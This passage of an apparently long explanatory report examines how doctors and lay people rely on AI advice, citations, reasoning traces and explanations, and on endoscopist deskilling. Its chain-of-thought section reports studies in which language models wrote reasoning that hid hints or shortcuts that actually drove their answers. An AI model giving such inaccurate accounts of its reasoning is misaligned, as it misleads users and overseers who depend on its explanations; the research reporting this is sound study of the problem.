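The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. The net gain of 87 answers is 11.8 percent of 736, and the average reflects only that difference. Correcting 187 answers and overturning 100 would have raised the average just as much, but few hospitals would want a tool with that result.

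The average is also a poor measure of how people handle wrong advice, because CORA seldom gave any. If the doctors had followed CORA in all 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong, they would have given 31 more wrong answers, but their accuracy would still have been 78.4 percent, well above the 70.8 percent they managed alone. A hospital that looked only at the average could conclude that the tool was a success even if its staff never caught an error. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95 percent of which used accuracy as their main measure.

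Of the 23 overturned answers, 17 came after wrong advice from CORA. In the other six cases, CORA had picked the same right answer as the doctor, who still changed it. The researchers don't explain these six. A cited passage may have made another option look better, or the doctor may have clicked on the wrong one. Wrong advice therefore accounts for at most 17 of the overturned answers, or 2.3 percent of all decisions.

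### Two measures of reliance

To separate the good effects of advice from the bad, the researchers used a pair of measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance covers people who start out wrong and get right advice, and it is the share of them who adopt that advice. Relative self-reliance covers people who start out right and get wrong advice, and it is the share of them who keep their own answer. For the doctors:

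relative AI reliance = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, both would be 100 percent. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 and 0, someone who never does scores 0 and 100, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 50 on each. The two figures add up to about 100 each time, so a higher total means that people can tell good advice from bad to some extent. The doctors' total was about 129.

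In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI system. Those who saw the advice without an explanation adopted right advice 29.6 percent of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9 percent of the time. They resisted wrong advice more often than the doctors did, but they also rejected most of the right advice. The two percentages add up to 101.5, and they would add up to 100 if people had accepted right and wrong advice equally often. These people therefore had almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

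Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer, because it's impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI. This is why the six unexplained reversals aren't counted. The measures also leave out the 44 decisions in which the doctor and CORA were both wrong. None of those decisions ended with the right answer, despite the passages from guidelines and a textbook.

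Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, found limited research on whether they are valid across different fields. Because both figures were above half, Chanda and colleagues describe the doctors' reliance as appropriate on the whole, though poorly calibrated. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a person with AI has to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The doctors didn't meet that standard, because their final accuracy of 82.6 percent beat their earlier score but not that of CORA alone, which was right 644 times out of 736, or 87.5 percent.

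### When a citation seemed to support the advice

The two measures came out almost equal for the doctors overall, but they moved in opposite directions depending on what the doctor thought of the citations:

| | Doctor thought a citation supported the advice | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

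When CORA was wrong, doctors abandoned 15 of their 23 right answers if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and two of 25 if none did.

These doctors had to read and rate every passage before they could change an answer, which is more checking than most people do with a chatbot's links. But they were checking whether each passage fitted CORA's answer, and a passage can seem to fit a wrong answer. For example, a textbook paragraph may discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

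The doctors reasonably took a supportive citation as a good sign but gave it too much weight. In 219 cases, either the doctor or CORA was right and the other was wrong. Among these, CORA was right 84 percent of the time when the doctor thought a citation supported its advice and 67 percent when the doctor thought none did, a difference of 17 points. The share of doctors who followed CORA differed by 50 points, from 75 percent with apparent support to 25 percent without it. The doctors therefore accepted too much wrong advice that seemed well sourced and rejected too much correct advice that didn't.

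The most striking result is based on very small counts. The 95 percent confidence interval for resistance to wrong advice runs from 17 to 53 percent with apparent support, and from 79 to 100 percent without it. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If three more doctors had kept their answers, the 35 percent figure would have been 48 percent.

The experiment also can't show that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds, because the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who was already wavering may have read a passage generously, while one who was sure of their original answer may have dismissed it. Chanda and colleagues cite another experiment that did vary the citations. People in that experiment trusted an AI's answers more when they came with citations,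 even randomly chosen ones. This suggests that citations themselves have some effect, but the participants weren't experts and only reported how much they trusted the answers.

To settle the question, researchers would have to present right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely cover the same topic, and with no passages. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

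### A weaker model in a controlled setting

CORA's answers in this experiment came from Llama-4 Scout, a model well behind the best available. The researchers chose it because a hospital can run it on its own computers, which helps protect patients' data, and can keep using the same version indefinitely. When they put OpenAI's GPT-5 into the same system, it answered 93.0 percent of a larger set of similar questions correctly. A stronger model would give doctors wrong advice less often, but the experiment can't show whether they would resist the remaining errors, which might be harder to spot.

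Other features of the experiment could have made the doctors perform better or worse than they would at work. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the doctors would judge the text alone. In a clinic, a well-known name beside a passage could give it false authority, or help a doctor to recognise a weak source. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient, and these were fewer than half of those available. CORA's citations might be less relevant on the rest.

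Retrieval improved Llama's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on the exam-style questions, but by 10.9 points on questions written from case reports published after the model's training. Searching for sources therefore helps most with material the model hasn't learned, and doctors are likely to ask for help with such unfamiliar cases. A clinic that removed the citations to prevent over-reliance would lose a way to check answers, and if it also removed retrieval, it would lose accuracy too.

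### How often citations fail to support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes three tests for a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader intends to do. Invented references fail the first test, while the real cases misdescribed in court filings fail the second.

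In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said they checked a model's references to validate its answers, and that this gave them a sense of security. One used Perplexity because it shows its sources. How much a citation should reassure doctors depends on how often the cited page supports the claim.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested whether the sources cited by seven language models supported their answers to 800 medical questions. Between 50 and 90 percent of the answers, depending on the model, weren't fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but its sources still didn't support about 30 percent of its individual statements.

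*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is a newer and much larger test of a system that people encounter without choosing to use it. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI summary. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages Google cited. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdict on 98 of 100 sampled claims.

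The cited pages didn't support 11.0 percent of the claims. In most of these cases, no cited page mentioned the claim. For 2.7 percent of all claims, a cited page contradicted it. One summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers couldn't read pages on social media and video sites, and if every such page had supported the claims citing it, the rate would have fallen to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers saved the pages. The rate measures how often a reader who opened the links would fail to find support, not how often the claims were false, since an unsupported claim can still be true.

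Oumi, an AI company, tested the same Google feature and found that cited sources supported only 67 percent of claims. Much of the difference may be due to Oumi's questions, which came from SimpleQA. Many of them are obscure, whereas news sites cover trending topics heavily.

| Test | Questions | Claims without support | Answers not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (GPT-4o with web search) | Medical | About 30% | Nearly half |
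| Xu and colleagues (Google) | Trending searches | 11% | 58% |
| Oumi (Google, with Gemini 3) | SimpleQA | 33% | 56% of the correct answers |

The last two columns differ so much because an answer counts as flawed if it contains even one unsupported claim, and Google's summaries for the trending searches contained about 13 claims each. Both figures for those searches are correct, but "one claim in nine" sounds far less worrying than "more than half of answers".

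More accurate answers don't necessarily have better citations. The Decoder reports that Google's summaries answered Oumi's questions more accurately after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that SimpleQA, the benchmark used for the accuracy scores, contains errors. That is a fair objection to the scores, but such errors matter much less when judging whether a linked page supports a claim.

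A citation to a reputable website also doesn't guarantee that the site supports the claim. Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of claims those sites supported. Health summaries had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8 percent, but there were only 74 of them.

An answer can be fully supported by its source and still be false, because the source can be out of date or wrong, as the bixonimania preprints were. This counts against Chanda and colleagues' reasoning that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer from CORA.

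Chanda and colleagues suggest that an assistant should warn the doctor when its search found little, and should show whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before the doctor changes an answer. These remedies are untested. The doctors had already judged whether the passages supported CORA, and this hadn't protected them from wrong advice, so the check would need to include a question such as "Does this passage rule out my original answer?" The check might also make doctors reject correct advice more often.

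### The cost of rejecting good advice

The doctors lost far more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. They turned down CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had started out wrong, and gave up their own right answer for CORA's wrong one in at most 17. If they had simply copied CORA every time, they would have gained those 61 answers and the six that they changed for no clear reason, and lost the 31 on which they had resisted an error:

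61 + 6 − 31 = 36 more right answers

This accounts for the whole gap between their 608 right answers and CORA's 644. Chanda and colleagues note that in earlier trials, where the language models gave no citations, doctors with AI also did no better than the AI alone.

This doesn't mean the doctors should have copied CORA. They couldn't have known it was more accurate than they were, because nobody gave them its record or told them which answers were right. Exam scoring also counts every mistake equally, while missing a skin cancer is much worse than prescribing an unnecessary cream. Copying would also have lost the benefit of the doctors' own judgment. In 692 of the 736 decisions, the doctor, CORA or both started with the right answer, so doctors who always knew which to believe would have scored 94.0 percent.

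Rejecting advice can do more harm where AI outperforms doctors by a wider margin. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal Science of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI system begins with little information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. Another language model has the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for.

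This is closer to practice than the multiple-choice questions in the CORA experiment. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, told Reuters no patient had ever come to him "with a nice summary".

The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the difficult cases, while general physicians with textbooks and the internet correctly diagnosed 36 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references solved 22 percent of the difficult cases. The system's lead on those cases is therefore smaller when physicians can use references, but it is still large.

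These scores give a rough idea of how many right diagnoses doctors could miss through under-reliance. For every 100 of the difficult cases, the system is right and the doctor wrong in at least 47 (83 − 36). The doctor is right and the system wrong in at most 17, because the system is wrong in only 17. Suppose the doctors saw the system's diagnoses and treated them as the dermatologists treated CORA's, rejecting about 36 percent of right advice and accepting about 35 percent of wrong advice. They would reject at least 17 right diagnoses and replace at most six of their own right diagnoses with wrong ones. This is only an illustration, since doctors might defer more on cases that baffle them.

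Microsoft's study didn't measure under-reliance, because it tested the doctors and the system separately. It also compared the system with individual generalists, who would normally send such patients to specialists. The simulations can't show whether any patient would have got better. The study is good evidence that ignoring the advice could do harm in cases like these, but it doesn't show how often doctors would ignore it.

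Some commentators conclude that doctors should stop correcting AI where it is clearly better. In a JAMA opinion article described by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that when AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats the two together. Vinod Khosla, a co-author, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI. The CORA results fit their argument, since the doctors' changes made the answers worse overall. But the doctors still caught 31 errors that would otherwise have gone through, and nobody has shown that they couldn't learn to reject correct advice less often.

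Patients can also fail to benefit from good advice. ScienceAlert describes a study in which chatbots alone got the right medical answer almost 95 percent of the time, while members of the public who used them got it less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. The gap may not be due entirely to people rejecting correct advice, since they may also leave out important symptoms or misunderstand the reply.

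Microsoft's next step is a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. The study will test the system on real patients, but the doctors again won't see its advice. To find out how much good advice doctors reject, the researchers would also have to show them the system's assessment after they had recorded their own, and let them change their minds.

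## Explanations shown to people who cannot check the answer

CORA showed passages, with no argument of its own, to doctors who could judge what they read. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a physics problem often gets an argument but knows too little to judge it. The argument might still reveal how the model reached its answer or help the reader work out whether the answer is right, but it can do one without the other.

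### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before their final answer. It often looks like a student's working. Writing it tends to improve the answers, but the text doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached them.

A faithful explanation reflects what actually led the model to its answer. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, it must identify every factor that mattered and correctly describe how those factors combined, but it doesn't have to list every calculation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) and from utility (whether it helps them do something, such as make a better decision).

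In an early demonstration of unfaithful explanations in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. They never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and they wrote detailed arguments for the letter even when it was wrong.

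Researchers have since compared explanations with what happens inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a remembered table of sums, including one for a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation included only the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but it had worked backwards from the hint.

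Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025 by giving them questions that included a suggested answer as a hint. When the hint influenced the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor thought that answer was correct. The hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged them in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of those cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8 percent of the time, nearly twice its rate in the earlier test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

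How often models appear to acknowledge a hint also depends on the scoring method. For the professor hint, one automatic method detected an acknowledgement in 53.9 percent of cases and another in 97.3 percent. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both of Young's methods found that every model sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer.

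Most users probably read the final answer rather than the trace, and final answers seem to omit the hint much more often. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers.

A reader of the full reasoning trace may still be unable to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured each step's importance by restarting small models from that step 50 times and counting how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again, which had no effect. When it later wrote that the error might be in the position of point A, the share of runs reaching the original answer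 rose from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that read the traces were poor at picking out the important steps. The study didn't test human readers.

Even specialists often assume that a model's chain of thought reflects what it computed. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and found 217 whose central claims depended on that assumption.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, however. Carrying the one wasn't all that Claude 3.5 Haiku did to add 36 and 59, but it is a good way to check that the answer is 95, provided the reader knows how to add.

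### Exam questions that most people couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

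The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closest to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A fourth saw a one-sided argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by a different model. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

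The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of answers judged correct that are actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
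| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of the wrong ones. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, but these results don't support that conclusion for the trace.

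Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for accuracy and for right answers accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, those two figures are enough to calculate the rest:

wrong answers accepted = 1 − (2 × accuracy − right answers accepted)

This gives 53 percent for the answer alone and 55 percent with the trace, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The one-sided argument fits the paper's conclusion a little better. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right answers by about 14.

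The group shown only the answer had the highest false trust of the five, yet the paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues attribute that group's result to its participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited the other groups from the same population.

False trust is a poor guide to how many errors people catch, because it also falls when people accept more right answers. That is why it was lower with the trace, even though people accepted just as many wrong answers. The trace made them less likely to reject right answers but did not visibly protect them against the model's errors.

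### How firm these results are

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. By a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent, the trace could have changed acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise, so a harmful effect is still possible. The apparent benefit could also be partly chance, since the data don't establish that the trace affected right answers more than wrong ones.

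The paper's significance tests don't settle this, because they compare each group only with the one that saw both sides. Two of the twelve tests of people's judgements found a significant difference. People who saw both sides judged more answers correctly than those who saw the answer alone, and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw a one-sided argument. But the appendix that reports these tests also gives simpler comparisons of these results, with margins of error that include a difference of zero.

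Four of the eight questions were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. The paper doesn't report results for the shared questions separately, so readers can't rule out that one group happened to get easier problems.

Participants also rated whether they could solve each problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, the situation the experiment was meant to study, people who saw the trace judged 58.9 percent of the answers correctly, and people who saw arguments for and against judged 56.7 percent correctly. People who saw a one-sided argument did little better, at 51.2 percent, than those who saw only the answer, at 46.7 percent. These subgroups are small, but the results don't suggest that the trace did the most harm to the people who knew least.

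People were poor judges of which explanations were faithful. They said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments, but for only 56.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's actual traces. A different model had written the one-sided arguments without seeing how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

A trace that seemed helpful wasn't a sign of a right answer either. People accepted 86.7 percent of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6 percent of the others. They judged the first group less accurately, getting 55.8 percent right compared with 66.7 percent. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because it had already convinced them.

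### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommend showing both sides, as a journal's reviewers do when they give the editor a paper's strengths and weaknesses. They describe this as the only explanation that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. But the summary explanation also did both, by smaller margins.

Showing people arguments for and against the answer, rather than the trace, reduced acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 7 points, so the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Seeing both sides seems to have made people more sceptical than the trace did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing both sides compared more favourably with the one-sided argument, reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right ones by 6.

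An example in the paper suggests why the benefit was limited. DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly, and another model then had to argue that the answer might be wrong. It listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, but none that DeepSeek-R1 had made. A model can write such a list about any answer, and a reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether any of the listed mistakes were actually made.

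Whether extra scepticism is worth having depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that people see both sides instead of the trace, and that they react as they did in this experiment:

| Made-up case: 1,000 answers | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong half the time | 36 | 37 |
| Model wrong 5% of the time | 4 | 69 |

In the second case, the change would reduce overall harm only if accepting a wrong answer did about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true for a drug dose but probably not for homework.

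A better version might show an argument against the answer only when a separate check has found a specific problem, such as a step that doesn't follow from the previous one. People would then see fewer objections, and each would give them more reason to doubt the answer. Palod and colleagues didn't test this.

### Mistakes in the reasoning that readers miss

Palod and colleagues asked people whether the answer was right, but not whether they had noticed anything wrong with the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people the second question. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a situation, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reasoning.

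| Planted error | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A missing step or consideration | 39.4% |
| None | 15.5% |

People could find a contradiction by reading the text closely, and an invented detail by comparing the text with the picture. An omission adds nothing false to the text, so the reader has to think of the missing point independently. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models without planting any errors in it. Checking each sentence may therefore miss the most likely kind of mistake.

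People's odds of reporting an error were about two-fifths lower when the answer used confident phrases such as "without doubt" than when its wording was neutral. Confident wording didn't noticeably change how far people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so a survey about trust would not have detected the effect.

People who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less critical, as it apparently did the police in Birmingham, or noticing an error may have made people disagree. People may detect fewer errors in ordinary use, because few of them have just been asked to look for one. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show how many people reached a wrong conclusion because they missed an error.

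### When an explanation makes checking easier

Earlier research gave good reason to expect the result that Palod and colleagues claimed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people did three kinds of task with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

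Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They think explanations often disappoint because most tasks don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation is. By this standard, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful or whether the reader feels they understand the system.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes a long time by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. The same check would show that 87 × 97 is wrong. Most participants could not check the answers to the exam problems so easily, because confirming a step in an integral takes much of the knowledge needed to do the integral.

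*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay for good results all affected how much people over-relied on the system. On this account, some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make checking easy enough.

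Most people can't investigate a claim about wind turbines from scratch, but they can read two short documents and see whether these support a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI system's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. Some people also got an explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some got neither. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

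| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Warren and colleagues therefore found no clear sign that explanations increased agreement with either right or wrong verdicts.

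In all three groups, people used correct verdicts far more often than wrong ones. The overall gap was 38 points, compared with at most 21 in the exam experiment. This fits the theory that people do better when they can check the answer, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and choices differed. Warren and colleagues credit the documents for the gap, but every participant had access to them. Without a group that lacked the documents, the study can't separate their effect from that of the certainty score or people's own knowledge.

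Convenience seems to have made a large difference to whether people read the sources. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on links to outside sources. In early trials, which had no time limit, people often focused on the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers then introduced a five-minute limit and asked people to judge the verdict instead of the claim.

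Explanations partly replaced checking the documents. Of the people given no explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those given one. Skipping the documents saves time if the explanation represents them accurately, but if it leaves something out, the reader loses the easiest way to notice.

People may also judge evidence badly even when they can easily access it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability. One wrote that they sided with the AI system when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified a source.

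## Endoscopists' performance after months of working with AI

The experiments on explanations tested how people judged particular answers, not whether regular use of AI changes how well they work without it. Some of the best-known evidence on the second question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop suggests deskilling, or loss of skill, but the patients also changed over those months, and a later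 study in Norway found no lasting fall.

### What the doctors found with and without AI

The growths are called adenomas, and removing them helps to prevent bowel cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate:

detection rate = colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma or cancer ÷ all colonoscopies

Patients of doctors with high adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't measure how many adenomas a doctor missed, and it depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 percent of younger ones.

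The AI system marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The centres introduced it in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare how the same doctors performed without AI before the system arrived and after they had got used to it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived.

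| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less motivated and focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. This supports part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts once the AI is off.

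The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. The fall was therefore mostly in less dangerous growths, although these numbers are too small to rule out a change in the serious ones.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The researchers didn't assign doctors at random to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may have risen less, because they were no longer doing the screening examinations.

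People from a waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. After adjustment for sex, being 60 or over, and alarming symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31 percent lower in the later group than in the earlier one. The researchers also point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. But the later patients were slightly younger, and more than a third of the records lacked a reason for the examination, so the adjustment may have missed important differences.

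The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt, because even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, that could explain why the rate fell both with AI and without it. Budzyń and colleagues instead argue that trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work has already got worse. The study can't show which explanation is right. Even the gap between the rates with AI on and off, 25.3 and 22.4 percent, could be due to chance.

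The size of the fall also varied greatly between centres. According to the published counts, the rate fell by about 12 points at the centre where it started highest and by less than one point at the centre where it started lowest. The researchers suggest that doctors with more skill may have had more to lose. They also acknowledge that an unusually high rate over three months tends to be partly luck, and is likely to be lower in the next three months whatever happens.

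They chose short periods deliberately, because the skills of doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience were unlikely to change for other reasons in that time. This fairly answers the objection that the doctors might have been getting worse anyway, but it also makes it harder to believe that AI weakened such a well-practised skill so quickly. The doctors did 734 colonoscopies with AI, an average of about 39 each, and each had already done more than 2,000, so a change in attention seems more plausible than a loss of ability.

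*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season changed between the two periods and that all the centres were in one country. In December 2025, Budzyń and two co-authors replied to letters about the study. They called it "hypothesis-generating" and said trials were needed to find out whether the effect was real.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest thing to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

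| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. So a modest loss is possible, but one as large as Poland's 31 percent looks unlikely. The comparison is rough, because the studies counted different growths and the Norwegian figure isn't adjusted for changes in the patients.

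Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may lower performance only until doctors stop using it. Their study also has weaknesses. It lasted more than three years, so improvement with practice could have hidden a decline, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the second isn't fully independent of the first.

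Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years. A journal editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it "a reassuring signal". But three years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill there too. The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

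A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it on similar patients. Changes in season, workload or waiting lists would then affect both groups equally.

### Checking less, failing to learn and losing a skill

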